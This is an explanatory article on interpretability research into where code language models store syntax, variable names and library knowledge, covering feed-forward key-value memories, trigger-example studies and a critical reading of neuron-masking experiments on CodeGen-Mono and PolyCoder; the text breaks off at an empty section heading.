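# Where code language models store what they know: feed-forward layers, attention, and the syntax, names and APIs of programming languages

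## How a code model is built and what it means to store something in it

A code language model is a neural network trained largely on source code to predict the next piece of a text. Programmers use such models through completion tools in their editors, such as GitHub Copilot. The models are transformers, the architecture used for language models in general. A transformer's behaviour depends on its weights (or parameters), billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. A model that completes `np.` with `array` must store some information about numpy, the Python library for numerical arrays, in those numbers. Researchers have been trying to find out where models store such information, which ranges from the syntax of a programming language to variable names and library calls, also known as APIs (application programming interfaces). The two main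 candidates are the transformer's attention layers and its feed-forward layers.

Libraries rename and retire functions, and a developer who could find the weights behind an outdated call might be able to change them without retraining the whole model. *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (Haider, Farooq and colleagues, 2024), which was partly motivated by this possibility, examined the feed-forward layers of two code models, Codegen-Mono and Polycoder, with 2.7 billion parameters each. Research of this kind requires access to the weights, which outsiders have only for open models. Most of the models studied have between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters.

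### One line of Python in a transformer

If a Python file opens with `import numpy as np` and later contains the unfinished line `val = np.`, a good model gives `array` a high probability of being the next token. A token is the unit of text a model processes, such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The unfinished line might split into the tokens `val`, `=`, `np` and `.`, though tokenizers differ.

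The model first turns each token into a vector, which is 4,096 numbers long in Llama-3.1-8B, a general model that Meta released in July 2024 and that researchers often use to study code. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream, a name that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each token position has its own. The vectors then pass through a stack of identical blocks, 32 of them in this model, and each block contains one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the two steps as

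z′ = z + Attn(Norm(z))

z″ = z′ + FF(Norm(z′))

where z is the residual stream as it enters the block, Norm rescales it, and FF is the feed-forward layer. The plus signs matter most here. Neither layer replaces the vector. Each adds something to it, and every later layer works from the sum.

The model predicts the next token from the vector at the dot's position. At the start, this vector encodes only that the token is a dot, so it is the same for every dot in every file. The attention layer computes a query vector from the dot and a key vector from each token up to and including the dot. It scores each key by its dot product with the query and turns the scores into proportions. It then computes a value vector from each of the same tokens, mixes these vectors in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the dot's vector. Several attention heads, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, do this in parallel with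 different weights. Information about `np`, and about the import line further up, can reach the dot this way.

The feed-forward layer takes only the dot's vector as input, so it can use information about `np` only if attention has already added it to that vector. After the last block, the model multiplies the dot's vector by an output matrix, called the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

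The architecture allows attention to fetch information and feed-forward layers to store it, but does not require this division. An attention head's value and output matrices together form a linear map from the vector at `np` to whatever the head adds at the dot. Training could shape this map to turn `np` into a vector that makes `array` more likely, and the association would then be stored in attention weights. The initial vector for the token `np` could also carry part of it.

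### What a feed-forward layer computes

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the classic feed-forward layer, leaving out constant terms, as

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here x is the incoming vector of length d, K and V are weight matrices with d_m rows of length d each, and f is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Multiplied out row by row, the same formula becomes a sum:

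FF(x) = f(x·k₁)·v₁ + f(x·k₂)·v₂ + … + f(x·k_m)·v_m

Each term is one neuron. Its row of K, the key, determines how strongly it responds to the incoming vector x. The product x·k is large when x points in the key's direction, and with ReLU a negative product gives a response of zero. The neuron's row of V, the value, is the vector it adds to the residual stream, scaled by the response. A neuron could therefore in principle work as an if-then rule. For example, if the incoming vector indicates a dot after the numpy alias, the neuron could add a vector that raises the scores of `array`, `zeros` and similar names. For this reason, keys are commonly interpreted as detecting patterns and values as writing the output. Geva and colleagues point out that the formula is close to that of an older design, the neural memory, which looks up stored values by comparing an input with keys. The only difference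 is that a neural memory applies a softmax to the responses, so that they sum to one.

(Attention also has "keys" and "values", but those are vectors that the model computes afresh for every token. The keys and values of a feed-forward layer are weights, the same for every input.)

The arithmetic of a feed-forward layer can always be read as keys and values, even in a network with random weights that has learned nothing. The interesting empirical claim is that the keys of a trained model respond to patterns a person would recognise, as Geva and colleagues reported for a model of English text.

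More recent models complicate matters by using a gated layer, which Noam Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). In the variant named SwiGLU, which the Llama models use, the formula is

FF(x) = (Swish(x·W_gate) ⊗ (x·W_in))·W_out

where ⊗ multiplies entry by entry and Swish is a smoothed relative of ReLU. A neuron now has two vectors on its input side, one in the gate matrix and one in W_in, and its response is the product of the two results. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, spell out a consequence that the key-value picture hides. When the gate is open, the other factor can be positive or negative, so the same neuron adds its output vector in one context and subtracts it in another. The neuron that promotes `array` after `np.` might suppress it elsewhere.

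In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) study CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and count a neuron as active when its gate value is above zero. This shows that something gets through, but not its sign or size. There is some evidence that the ungated branch carries much of the content. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports the effect, in several small models, of freezing each branch in turn so that it no longer varied within a matched pair of inputs. Freezing the ungated branch restored two to eight times as much of the signal under study as freezing the gate did. That signal concerned truth, not code, so the ratio itself may not transfer.

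### How many of the weights are feed-forward weights

Papers on feed-forward layers often begin by noting that these layers hold two thirds of a transformer's parameters. The figure follows from the classic design, in which attention uses four d × d matrices (query, key, value and output), for a total of 4d² weights. The feed-forward layer has two matrices, K and V, each with 4d² weights at the usual hidden width of 4d. It therefore holds 8d² of the 12d² weights in each block. Haider and colleagues repeat the two-thirds figure for code models.

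For Llama-3.1-8B it is too low. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the widths: vectors of length 4,096, a feed-forward hidden width of 14,336, 32 attention heads, and only 8 key/value heads. The last number reflects grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to make the model faster to run. Each head is 128 wide, so the key and value matrices shrink to 4,096 × 1,024. The configuration file that Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, hosts for a compressed copy of the model confirms these numbers and shows that the layers have no constant terms to add. One block therefore contains:

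| Matrix | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Attention, key | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,194,304 |
| Attention, value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,194,304 |
| Attention, output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Feed-forward, gate | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58,720,256 |
| Feed-forward, input | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58,720,256 |
| Feed-forward, output | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58,720,256 |

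Attention has 41.9 million weights and the feed-forward layer has 176.2 million, or 81% of the block. This share is higher than in the classic design because sharing keys and values cuts attention from 4d² to 2.5d² weights, while the feed-forward layer grows from 8d² to 10.5d². That growth comes from Meta's choice of a hidden width of 3.5 times d, since a gated layer with a width of 8/3 times d would have the same 8d² weights as the classic one. In Qwen2.5-32B, a larger open model from Alibaba, the feed-forward share is 87%, calculated from the widths that *Reviser* (2026) lists for it (5,120 and 27,648, again with 8 key/value heads).

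These shares leave out the table that turns tokens into vectors at the start of the model and the one that turns vectors into scores at the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tables are separate and hold about 525 million weights each. With them included, feed-forward layers hold about 70% of the model's 8.03 billion weights.

These parameter counts measure capacity, not where knowledge is stored, but they provide a baseline. If what the model has learned were spread evenly over the weights of its blocks, about four fifths of it would be in the feed-forward layers. A finding that most of the important weights for some task are feed-forward weights is therefore informative only if their share is clearly above four fifths.

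### Syntax, names in the file, and library knowledge

Code mixes content of quite different origins, and a result about one kind need not hold for another.

Some of what a code model learns is syntax. Python, for example, requires a colon after `for i in range(10)` before the loop's body, and this rule is the same in every Python file. The model has to store such rules in its weights, but there are few of them, and the training data contains an enormous number of examples of each.

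A file also defines names of its own. If a script sets `max_retries = 5` and later reads `while attempts < max_`, the right continuation is `retries`, because the script's author chose that name. The model cannot have learned this choice in training, so it has to get the name from the text in front of it. The model carries that information in its activations, the vectors it computes for one input and then discards. The weights must contain a procedure for finding an earlier name and copying it. Attention is the obvious place to look for that procedure, because only attention moves information between positions.

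Library knowledge is different again, because a file that imports numpy doesn't list what numpy contains. The line `x = np.arrange(10)` is grammatically valid Python, but it crashes because the function is called `arange`. A model that writes `arange` correctly without an example in the file must have learned the name in training and stored it in its weights in some form.

Predicting a single token can draw on grammar, context and knowledge from training. In `val = np.` the grammar requires a name after the dot, the import line establishes that `np` means numpy, and the model learned in training that `array` is a likely next token. This makes experiments easy to misread. If `np.array` appears three lines earlier, the model can copy it, so a correct completion is weak evidence that it knows the library. Conversely, a correct completion may not show that the model used the import, because programmers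 abbreviate numpy to `np` so consistently that the model may complete the line without it.

### Readable, needed, stored

Saying that a feed-forward layer "contains" numpy knowledge can mean at least three things: that someone can tell from the layer's activations that numpy is involved, that the model stops completing `np.` correctly when the layer is damaged, or that the layer's weights store the association between `np.` and `array`. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the next, and researchers test each with different methods.

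A probe tests whether information is readable from a model's internal vectors. It is a small classifier, typically a logistic regression, trained to predict some property from those vectors. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) applies such classifiers separately to the residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs. If a probe on the vector at the dot after a name can tell numpy aliases from other names, the information is present at that point. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that such a result is correlational. The model may not use the information, and an earlier layer may have put it there.

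The logit lens also concerns readability, but it needs no training. It takes the residual stream after some intermediate layer and applies the model's own final step to it:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h)·W_U

with W_U the unembedding matrix. The output is the prediction the model would make if no later layer added anything, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes it. If `array` tops the list after layer 20, the vector at that depth already favours `array`, though the lens does not identify the component that brought this about. A blank result is harder to interpret. The vector may hold the information in a form that later layers still have to convert, and the tuned lens, a trained variant, tries to compensate for those missing steps.

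Researchers test whether a model needs a component by ablation, or masking, which sets a neuron's activation or weights to zero, and then measure what the model does worse. Haider and colleagues masked keys linked to numpy and compared the damage to numpy predictions with the damage to everything else, while Kargaran and colleagues measured how much worse their models predicted code in each of several languages. A large and specific loss is good evidence that the component matters for that behaviour, but weaker evidence that it stores the relevant knowledge. Suppose a head only carries "this is numpy" from `np` to the dot. If it is set to zero, the model can no longer produce `array`, even if every association between numpy and its functions is still stored in a later feed-forward layer. Ablation can also miss components that matter, because if two neurons do the same work, removing either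 one may change nothing.

Sun and colleagues took pairs of models with the same architecture, a base model and a version further trained to follow instructions, and tested which components could transfer the new ability to the base model. For each attention head and each neuron, they copied its activation from the trained model's run into the base model's run on the same input and, separately, copied its weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, on the task of writing an answer wholly in capital letters, the two methods identified different components. Copying activations mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers. Ablating a few of these heads severely reduced performance, but putting them into the base model recovered little of the behaviour. Copying weights identified neurons in the early layers. Removing these neurons did more damage, and putting them into the base model recovered much more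 of the behaviour. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads gather and route a signal that the neurons' weights produce.

The comparison put attention heads at some disadvantage. Because heads can share key and value matrices, Sun and colleagues moved only a head's query and output weights, which left out anything stored in the value matrices. The behaviour they tested was also instruction following, which a model learns late and from comparatively little data, and it may not be stored in the same way as the thousands of library calls that a code model learns in its main training. A matching experiment on numpy would need two copies of one model, only one of which had learned the library's functions. It would have to show that moving a few weights from that copy to the other is enough to make the second copy continue `np.` with `array`.

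## What single feed-forward keys respond to

Most of the evidence that a key responds to something recognisable comes from one procedure. Researchers run a large collection of text through a model, record how strongly a key responds at each point, and read the passages with the highest responses, which are called the key's trigger examples. The idea is older than transformers. Geva and colleagues applied it to the feed-forward keys of a language model trained on Wikipedia text, and Haider and colleagues later applied it to code.

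### Trigger examples in a model of Wikipedia text

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, which Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli had trained on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 keys, for a total of 65,536. They drew ten keys at random from each layer and computed the response of each of these 160 keys to every prefix of every sentence in the training text. For example, the prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".

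For each key, one graduate student in natural language processing then read the 25 prefixes with the highest response. The students noted every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25 and marked it as shallow, such as a recurring phrase, or semantic, such as a recurring topic. They found at least one pattern for every key and an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern.

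The prefixes that most strongly activated one key in layer 1 ended with the word "substitutes", whether the sentence was about art, the German military or football. The top prefixes for a key in layer 16 were about television shows and had no obvious wording in common. Some keys responded to both wording and topic. Most of the top prefixes for a key in layer 5 ended with "press", as in pressing a button or a wrestler's gorilla press, but several were also related to journalism. Shallow patterns, such as a shared last word, dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns, such as a shared topic, became more common in layers 10 to 16.

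Geva and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on human judgment. For 100 random keys per layer, they took each key's top 50 triggers, deleted the first token, the last token or a random one, and computed the response again. Deleting the last token changed the response more than deleting the first. This effect was smaller in the upper layers, as one would expect if keys there respond to more than the last word.

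To work as an if-then rule, a neuron also needs a value that fits its key. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's output matrix to score every token, then compared the top-scoring token with the one that actually followed the key's strongest trigger. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess, so only a small minority of neurons pass this strict test even in the upper layers. For one neuron in layer 15, the value's top-scoring token is "part", which followed 92% of the key's top 50 triggers.

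Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, ignored the keys and tested only whether the tokens that a value favours belong together. Annotators read the 30 highest-scoring tokens for ten random values per layer, in the Wikipedia model and in GPT-2, and looked for patterns that covered at least four tokens. One GPT-2 value favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The annotators assigned 55% of the tokens to a pattern in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2, and found patterns in every layer, not just the upper ones. When they read random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values, they still assigned 23% and 16% of the tokens to a pattern. The key experiments have no such comparison, so they don't show how many of their patterns people would also find in random vectors.

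### The same procedure on Python, Go and Java

Haider and colleagues chose two models of the same size that were trained differently. CodeGen-Mono was trained first on mostly English text, then on code in six languages, and finally on Python alone. PolyCoder was trained on GitHub code in 12 languages. Both have 32 layers and use vectors of length 2,560. Each layer has 2,560 × 4 keys, so each model has 2,560 × 4 × 32 = 327,680 keys.

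The study used 5,000 files each of Python, Go and Java from GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars, about 1.5 million lines of Python, 2.2 million of Go and 0.6 million of Java. It ran code prefixes from these files through the models and kept the 50 prefixes that activated each key most strongly. The printed examples are single lines or parts of lines, and in a later experiment on the same files, each prefix of a line counts as one example. If the prefixes here also began at the start of a line, the models never saw the import statements or the surrounding function, so the experiment could not show whether a key depends on them.

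With 327,680 keys and 50 triggers for each, there was too much to read by hand, so Haider and colleagues narrowed the search with regular expressions (text search patterns). To find keys related to numpy, they kept those with `np.` in at least one of their 50 triggers. This left 114,020 keys, or 35% of the total. They sorted these into five ranges by how many of the 50 triggers matched, then picked five keys at random from each range in each layer. Some ranges held fewer than five keys, so they read 15 to 25 keys per layer for each API.

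The filter is loose, since a key passes if just one of its 50 triggers matches. If only 0.85% of Python prefixes contained `np.`, a random set of 50 would include at least one about 35% of the time, so the figure of 114,020 is hard to interpret without the base rate, which Haider and colleagues do not report. They also print the regular expression with an unescaped dot, which matches any character. Taken literally, it would match `input` and `unpack` too, though they may have dropped a backslash in print. Sorting the keys by number of matches helps, since 40 numpy triggers out of 50 would hardly occur by chance.

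These are the six keys they show for CodeGen-Mono on Python, each with some of its triggers:

| Layer | Key | Label | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | keyword `frame` | `frame_ab.shape[2]`; `start_frame_num = start_frame` |
| 7 | 1 | keyword `assert` | `self.assertIsNone(ret.exception)` |
| 11 | 4 | slicing | `priors[:, 2:])`; `lrs[:, -5:-4, :, :]` |
| 14 | 3187 | mathematics | `m = np.max(np.abs(covmean.imag))`; `# B - A * W ^2` |
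| 26 | 18 | images | `rgb = color.lab2rgb(lab.astype(np.float64))`; `low resolution photo of the {}.` |
| 32 | 2 | loss functions | `g_vggloss *= self.lambda_vgg`; `(l_d_real + l_d_fake).backward()` |

Slicing is Python's notation for taking part of an array, and a loss function measures how wrong a neural network's output is during training. The mathematics key, the most interesting of the six, responds to calls of numpy functions and also to a formula inside a comment, which shares hardly any text with the other triggers. Haider and colleagues mention another key that responded to image code and also to a line that initialised an array with `[0,255]`, the usual range of pixel brightness, but didn't mention images.

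PolyCoder gave similar results. On Go, a key in layer 1 responded to `runtime`, one in layer 22 to constants set to numeric codes such as `0xb1`, and one in layer 26 to checks and errors in network code. On Python, a key in layer 15 responded to saving and loading figures, arrays or pickled objects.

### Syntax low, semantics high

Haider and colleagues conclude that the lower layers capture syntactic patterns and the higher layers abstract concepts and semantics. Their examples support something weaker.

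Most of the early keys respond to particular words rather than to grammar. `frame`, `has` and `add` are pieces of names that programmers made up, `runtime` is a Go package, and `randn` (layer 8 of PolyCoder) is a numpy function. `assert` is a reserved word in Python, but that key responds to method names like `assertIsNone`. Only `func`, which opens a function definition in Go, is clearly part of a language's syntax. If knowing that `randn` exists counts as library knowledge, then some of the "syntax" in the lower layers is library knowledge.

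Some keys in the upper layers look rather grammatical. The Java key labelled "loops", in layer 31 of 32, responds to lines that begin with `for` or `while`, and a key in layer 30 responds to both styles of Go comment, `//` and `/*`. Haider and colleagues themselves point out an exception in the other direction. A key in layer 8 responded to Java error-handling code, such as `log.error`, `System.err.println` and `Assert.fail`, although most of their other examples at that depth were single words. They take this as a sign that the boundary between the two kinds of layer isn't sharp.

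Haider and colleagues also argue that the higher keys cannot be tracking single words, because the triggers for a given key rarely share a word. This argument holds for the mathematics key but is weaker for others. They label one key in layer 31 of PolyCoder "declarations with arrays", but all three of its printed triggers contain `dtype=`, the argument that sets an array's number type. The slicing key at layer 11 has the same problem, and they concede that it may only be responding to the colon. Deleting the colon from the triggers and measuring the response again, as Geva and colleagues did with the last word, could have settled this, but Haider and colleagues report no such test.

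A label can also be too broad. The third printed trigger for the loss key in layer 32 is `math.ceil(math.log(sr_factor,1 / self.scale_factor))`. Haider and colleagues report that one of this key's triggers is a loss formula that never mentions the word "loss", and they seem to mean this line. It looks more like a calculation of how many steps it takes to enlarge an image, with "sr" for super-resolution. The other two triggers look like training code for networks that generate images, including one network that learns to tell real pictures from fake ones. The key might respond to code from projects of that type in general, not only to their losses. Three lines out of 50 are too few to decide between these readings, and a second reader might have chosen another label.

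Haider and colleagues give no count of labels per layer and no measure of how often two readers would agree. The printed keys are examples chosen to make a point, and even the several hundred keys behind them are not a fair sample of a layer, since a key only entered the pool if its triggers matched an API or construct the researchers had searched for. A key for closing brackets would get in only by luck, as would a numpy key whose triggers call `array` directly after `from numpy import array`. They searched this way to find the keys for a given API and then mask them, which random sampling would not allow. But the depth trend in code therefore rests on impressions, whereas Geva and colleagues could count labels on randomly drawn keys.

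I would expect some trend of this kind to be real.

### Keys with more than one meaning

Some keys, which interpretability researchers call polysemantic, fit no single label. Haider and colleagues show three in CodeGen-Mono. One, in layer 29, responded to a line that reads data from a buffer, a comment about image dimensions, and a test class declaration. They left such keys out of their later masking experiment to avoid possible side effects, but don't say how many they found.

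Whether a key is polysemantic also depends on who interprets its triggers. Another of the three keys, in layer 18, has one trigger that reads labels from a buffer with `np.frombuffer`, one that converts the variable `euler_angles` with `np.asarray`, and one that calls `array_frombytes`.

All three lines turn some other kind of data into an array, so the key could be filed under "array conversion". Haider and colleagues see labels, angles and bytes, with no common concept. Code can reasonably be sorted by topic or by operation, and a key that looks mixed under one can look consistent under the other.

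A clearer case is neuron 8893 in layer 5 of a Llama model, which is a general language model. *NeuronScope* (2026) lists three explanations for this neuron. It responds to words like "calculate" and "compute", to the start of comments and code blocks, and to incomplete or faulty snippets with placeholders. The explanations describe separate groups of text, although a comment such as `# Calculate the total` above an unwritten function could fit all three.

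### What the strongest triggers leave out

The Python files contain about 1.5 million lines, averaging 15.5 tokens each. Counting each prefix of a line as one example gives about 23 million examples, so a key's top 50 are about one in 460,000. The key's responses to the rest also affect the model's predictions. In the Wikipedia model, a typical prefix activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer, so the average key must have been active on at least a tenth of all prefixes. The annotators read 25 prefixes per key, out of about ten million that would activate it in a training text of 100 million tokens.

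These weaker responses may differ in content from the strongest ones. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) cites an earlier finding that 31% of neurons in image networks are polysemantic in their highest range of activation. Its own inspection of 128 neurons over all ranges put the share at about 85%. For language models, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as the work on code, examined how Llama-3.2-3B responds to news articles. One unit's mid-range responses were to articles about computer chips. Near the upper end of its range, technology was mixed with business news, and near the lower end with sport and world affairs. Reading only the top of the range would have given a partly wrong idea of the unit's main subject. The study examined single coordinates of the vectors between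 layers, not feed-forward neurons, and its text was not code, so the result is only a reason for caution when interpreting feed-forward keys in code models.

The pattern a unit seems to respond to also depends on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the ten sentences that most strongly activated single units in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model, in each of four collections of text. In questions from the website Quora, unit 221 seemed to respond to the meaning of song titles. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates, and in novels they described people taking things out of bags and pockets. The units they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

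PolyCoder may also have a key whose apparent meaning depends on the corpus. Haider and colleagues read the model's keys separately for each language, and they label key 4 of layer 1 "keyword runtime" on Go files and "keyword add" on Python files. If the numbers identify neurons, one neuron got two meanings, each of which looked clean on its own corpus. But 17 of the 24 labeled keys in the four tables have numbers below 100, although each layer has 10,240 keys and a random draw of 24 would usually include none that low. The numbers might instead be positions in a shorter list, in which case the match isn't evidence of a shared neuron and the tables don't identify which neurons were labeled.

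A corpus in a single language also cannot reveal a condition that all its files meet, such as the language itself. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a neuron in layer 6 of Pythia-1B, a general open model, that responds to the word `return` only in Go code, though many other languages use the word. In a corpus of only Go files, this neuron would look like a plain detector for `return`. The condition was found by comparing the neuron's responses in Go with its responses elsewhere. The paper also reports that many neurons for code do not activate inside comments, which a list of top triggers would not show.

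Readers also find patterns in top-ten lists for directions that don't correspond to a single neuron. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for real units, 82% of the lists for random directions, and only 14% of random sets of sentences. The patterns were real, but they did not show that a single unit was a meaningful part of the model. One reason, according to the study, is that sentences with similar meanings lie close together in BERT's vector space, so the far end of almost any direction tends to hold a cluster of similar sentences. Code from a limited set of projects could easily behave the same way.

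Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, also read the top triggers of single neurons, this time in a more recent general model with gated feed-forward layers. They picked 50 random neurons from layer 13 of Google's Gemma-2-2B and searched 200 million tokens of web text for the ten passages that activated each one most. One author judged the lists without knowing which method had produced them. Six neurons responded to surface features such as a particular word, and eight responded to a concept. The author could find no pattern for the other 36, whereas Geva and colleagues had found one for every key they examined. Part of the gap must come from the rule Geva and colleagues used, which accepted any pattern found in three prefixes out of 25, but the different model, different layer design and shorter lists could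 also have contributed.

Ye and colleagues also ran an automatic version of the test. A language model reads some texts that activate a neuron, writes a short description, and uses it to predict which other texts will activate the neuron. A perfect score is 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons of a middle layer scored 0.75, and the same layer with random weights scored 0.66. In Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.71 and 0.68. An untrained network therefore reaches most of the trained network's score, so only the difference can count as evidence of learned content.

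### Neuron readings in newer code models

Later studies of code models mostly start from a known category, such as a programming language, and look for the neurons that respond to it, instead of starting from a neuron and collecting its trigger examples. Kargaran and colleagues measured how evenly a neuron's activity spreads over programming languages. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) combined a neuron's activation with the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the activation would alter the model's error.

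In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tests neurons in a newer open model, OpenCoder-1.5B, on generated prompts, because passages from real files leave too much uncontrolled. If a neuron responds to lines with a `for` loop, the cause could be the loop, the word `for`, the variable names or the depth of indentation. One set of prompts contains `for` loops, with names, nesting and surrounding code drawn at the rates he found in 253,398 public Python files. A second contains the word `for` in other roles, such as in a comment, a string or a list comprehension. A third consists of ordinary code. A neuron's score is its mean response to the first set minus its mean response to the second, divided by how much its response usually varies on ordinary code. He draws the loop and word prompts twice and uses the disagreement between the two rounds to estimate how much of a score is noise.

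Applied to PolyCoder's loop key, this design would show whether the key responds to loops or just to `for` and `while`. It uses average responses, so the middle of a neuron's range counts as well as the top. But it can only find what the researcher has listed. Wilam's list has 206 constructs, covering Python's grammar and built-in names, and he built prompts for 188 of them. Numpy isn't on the list, so the method would not have found a neuron that responds to a formula in a comment as it does to a call to `np.sin`. He also hasn't measured whether the scores hold for real code as well as for generated prompts.

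Using the same kind of reading, Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 Python constructs through OpenCoder's training on two trillion tokens. For every construct, the set of most responsive neurons was still changing at the last saved version of the model. When he removed from the finished model the neurons that had carried a construct after 84 billion tokens, the damage was no greater than from removing random neurons. Yet on the 16 constructs whose grammar dictates the next token, the model's error reached its lowest level within the first 4% of training. Labels like those for CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder therefore describe one saved version of a model, and more training on the same data could move the content to other neurons.

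## Silencing the keys tied to one API

A key's triggers show what it responds to, but not whether the model relies on it. To test this, Haider and colleagues zeroed the keys they had linked to an API and measured how many more predictions the model got wrong. They treat this masking as a simple case of model editing, so they also checked how much it harmed the model's performance on everything else.

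### The masking experiment

Haider and colleagues took the keys that had `np.` in at least one of their top 50 triggers and set all the weights of each one to zero. The product x·k is then zero for every input, f(0) is zero too, and the neuron's value vector drops out of the layer's sum. (Many feed-forward layers also add a constant b to the product. Zeroing only the key would then leave a fixed contribution, f(b)·v, on every input. Haider and colleagues' formula has no such constant.)

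They measured accuracy before and after masking on the same two sets of 10,000 lines. Every line in one set contained the API, and the model had to predict the token right after its name. Given `val = np.`, for example, the right answer was `array`. Java has no prefixes like `np.`, so for Java the model had to predict the method call itself, such as `.equals(` after `System.out.println(mystr`. The other set contained only lines without the API, and the model had to predict the next token.

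The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides the loss on the API by the loss on other code.

| Model and language | API | On the API | Loss | On other code | Loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono, Python | `np.` | 61.06 → 41.07 | 19.99 | 61.53 → 58.10 | 3.43 | 5.8 |
| CodeGen-Mono, Python | `torch.` | 59.32 → 48.36 | 10.96 | 61.74 → 60.70 | 1.04 | 10.5 |
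| PolyCoder, Python | `np.` | 55.19 → 41.26 | 13.93 | 80.18 → 76.18 | 4.00 | 3.5 |
| PolyCoder, Python | `torch.` | 54.61 → 34.77 | 19.84 | 79.92 → 77.38 | 2.54 | 7.8 |
| PolyCoder, Go | `log.` | 69.23 → 62.13 | 7.10 | 71.52 → 70.60 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| PolyCoder, Go | `time.` | 67.23 → 35.42 | 31.81 | 71.52 → 64.56 | 6.96 | 4.6 |
| PolyCoder, Java | `.equals(` | 75.59 → 63.09 | 12.50 | 79.91 → 77.87 | 2.04 | 6.1 |
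| PolyCoder, Java | `.get(` | 47.67 → 23.52 | 24.15 | 79.77 → 68.87 | 10.90 | 2.2 |

For `torch.` in PolyCoder, the paper reports a 4.0 drop in accuracy on other code, but the two accuracies next to it differ by only 2.54. The row above also reports a drop of 4.0, so this may be a copying error. Using the printed figure would lower the ratio from 7.8 to 5.0.

### What the eight results support

Masking lowered accuracy 2.2 to 10.5 times as much on the API as on other code across all eight rows. Haider and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge is localized and that precise editing is plausible. The consistent direction is decent evidence that the chosen keys matter more for the API than for code in general. It is harder to tell how much more, because the two accuracies come from different tasks.

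After `np.`, the model has to name one of many functions. In other code, many tokens are easier to predict, such as closing brackets, colons or the second half of a name, and damage to the model may raise the error rate less on them. A result can also reverse depending on whether the increase in errors is measured in percentage points or relative to the original error rate. Masking the keys for `.get(` raised the error rate on that call from 52.3% to 76.5%, and on other code from 20.2% to 31.1%. The increase was larger on the call in percentage points (24.2 against 10.9), but larger on other code in relative terms (54% against 46%). The other seven rows keep the same direction on both scales.

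Haider and colleagues tested each mask only on its own API and on a mixture of everything else, where a loss on `torch.` would hardly show. Testing the masked model on a second API would have been a fairer comparison. If zeroing the numpy keys also hurt predictions after `torch.`, the keys would probably serve library calls or array code in general.

A small loss of accuracy on other code adds up because there is much more of it. If one token in a hundred follows `np.`, then for every 10,000 tokens the masked CodeGen-Mono would make about 20 more errors after `np.` and about 340 more elsewhere. Haider and colleagues describe the loss outside the API as not significant, but a programmer using the masked model would see most of the extra errors there.

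The remaining accuracy is also hard to interpret. After masking, CodeGen-Mono still predicted 41% of the tokens after `np.` correctly. Part of this could come from always guessing the most common function, but the paper gives no score for that strategy. It also doesn't report the model's wrong predictions. A model that writes `zeros` instead of `array` has kept some information about numpy, while one that writes a bracket has lost much more.

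### How many keys were zero?

Haider and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy on the API did not fall to zero. They used only the top 50 triggers, so they masked only a small percentage of all keys, and they did not mask polysemantic keys. But 35% of the model's keys had passed the `np.` filter, and the selection rule as stated would mask all of them except the polysemantic ones. They don't explain how they identified polysemantic keys in a set too large to read by hand, or report how many keys they masked for any API.

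How to read the table depends on how many keys were masked. If silencing a few hundred keys removed a third of the model's correct predictions after `np.`, numpy knowledge is highly concentrated. If the mask covered 100,000 keys, the surprising result would be how little performance fell on other code. The masks probably also differed in size between APIs. APIs with larger losses on their own calls tended to have larger losses on other code (the rank correlation is about 0.9). Larger masks would explain this if they did more damage of every kind, though the APIs could differ for other reasons. `.get(` is a common method name, so it may well have appeared in the triggers of many unrelated keys.

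The test lines came from the same collection of files as the triggers, so some of the lines used to choose which keys to mask could also have been used to test the mask. Using separate files for the two steps would have avoided this.

### Controls for a masking test

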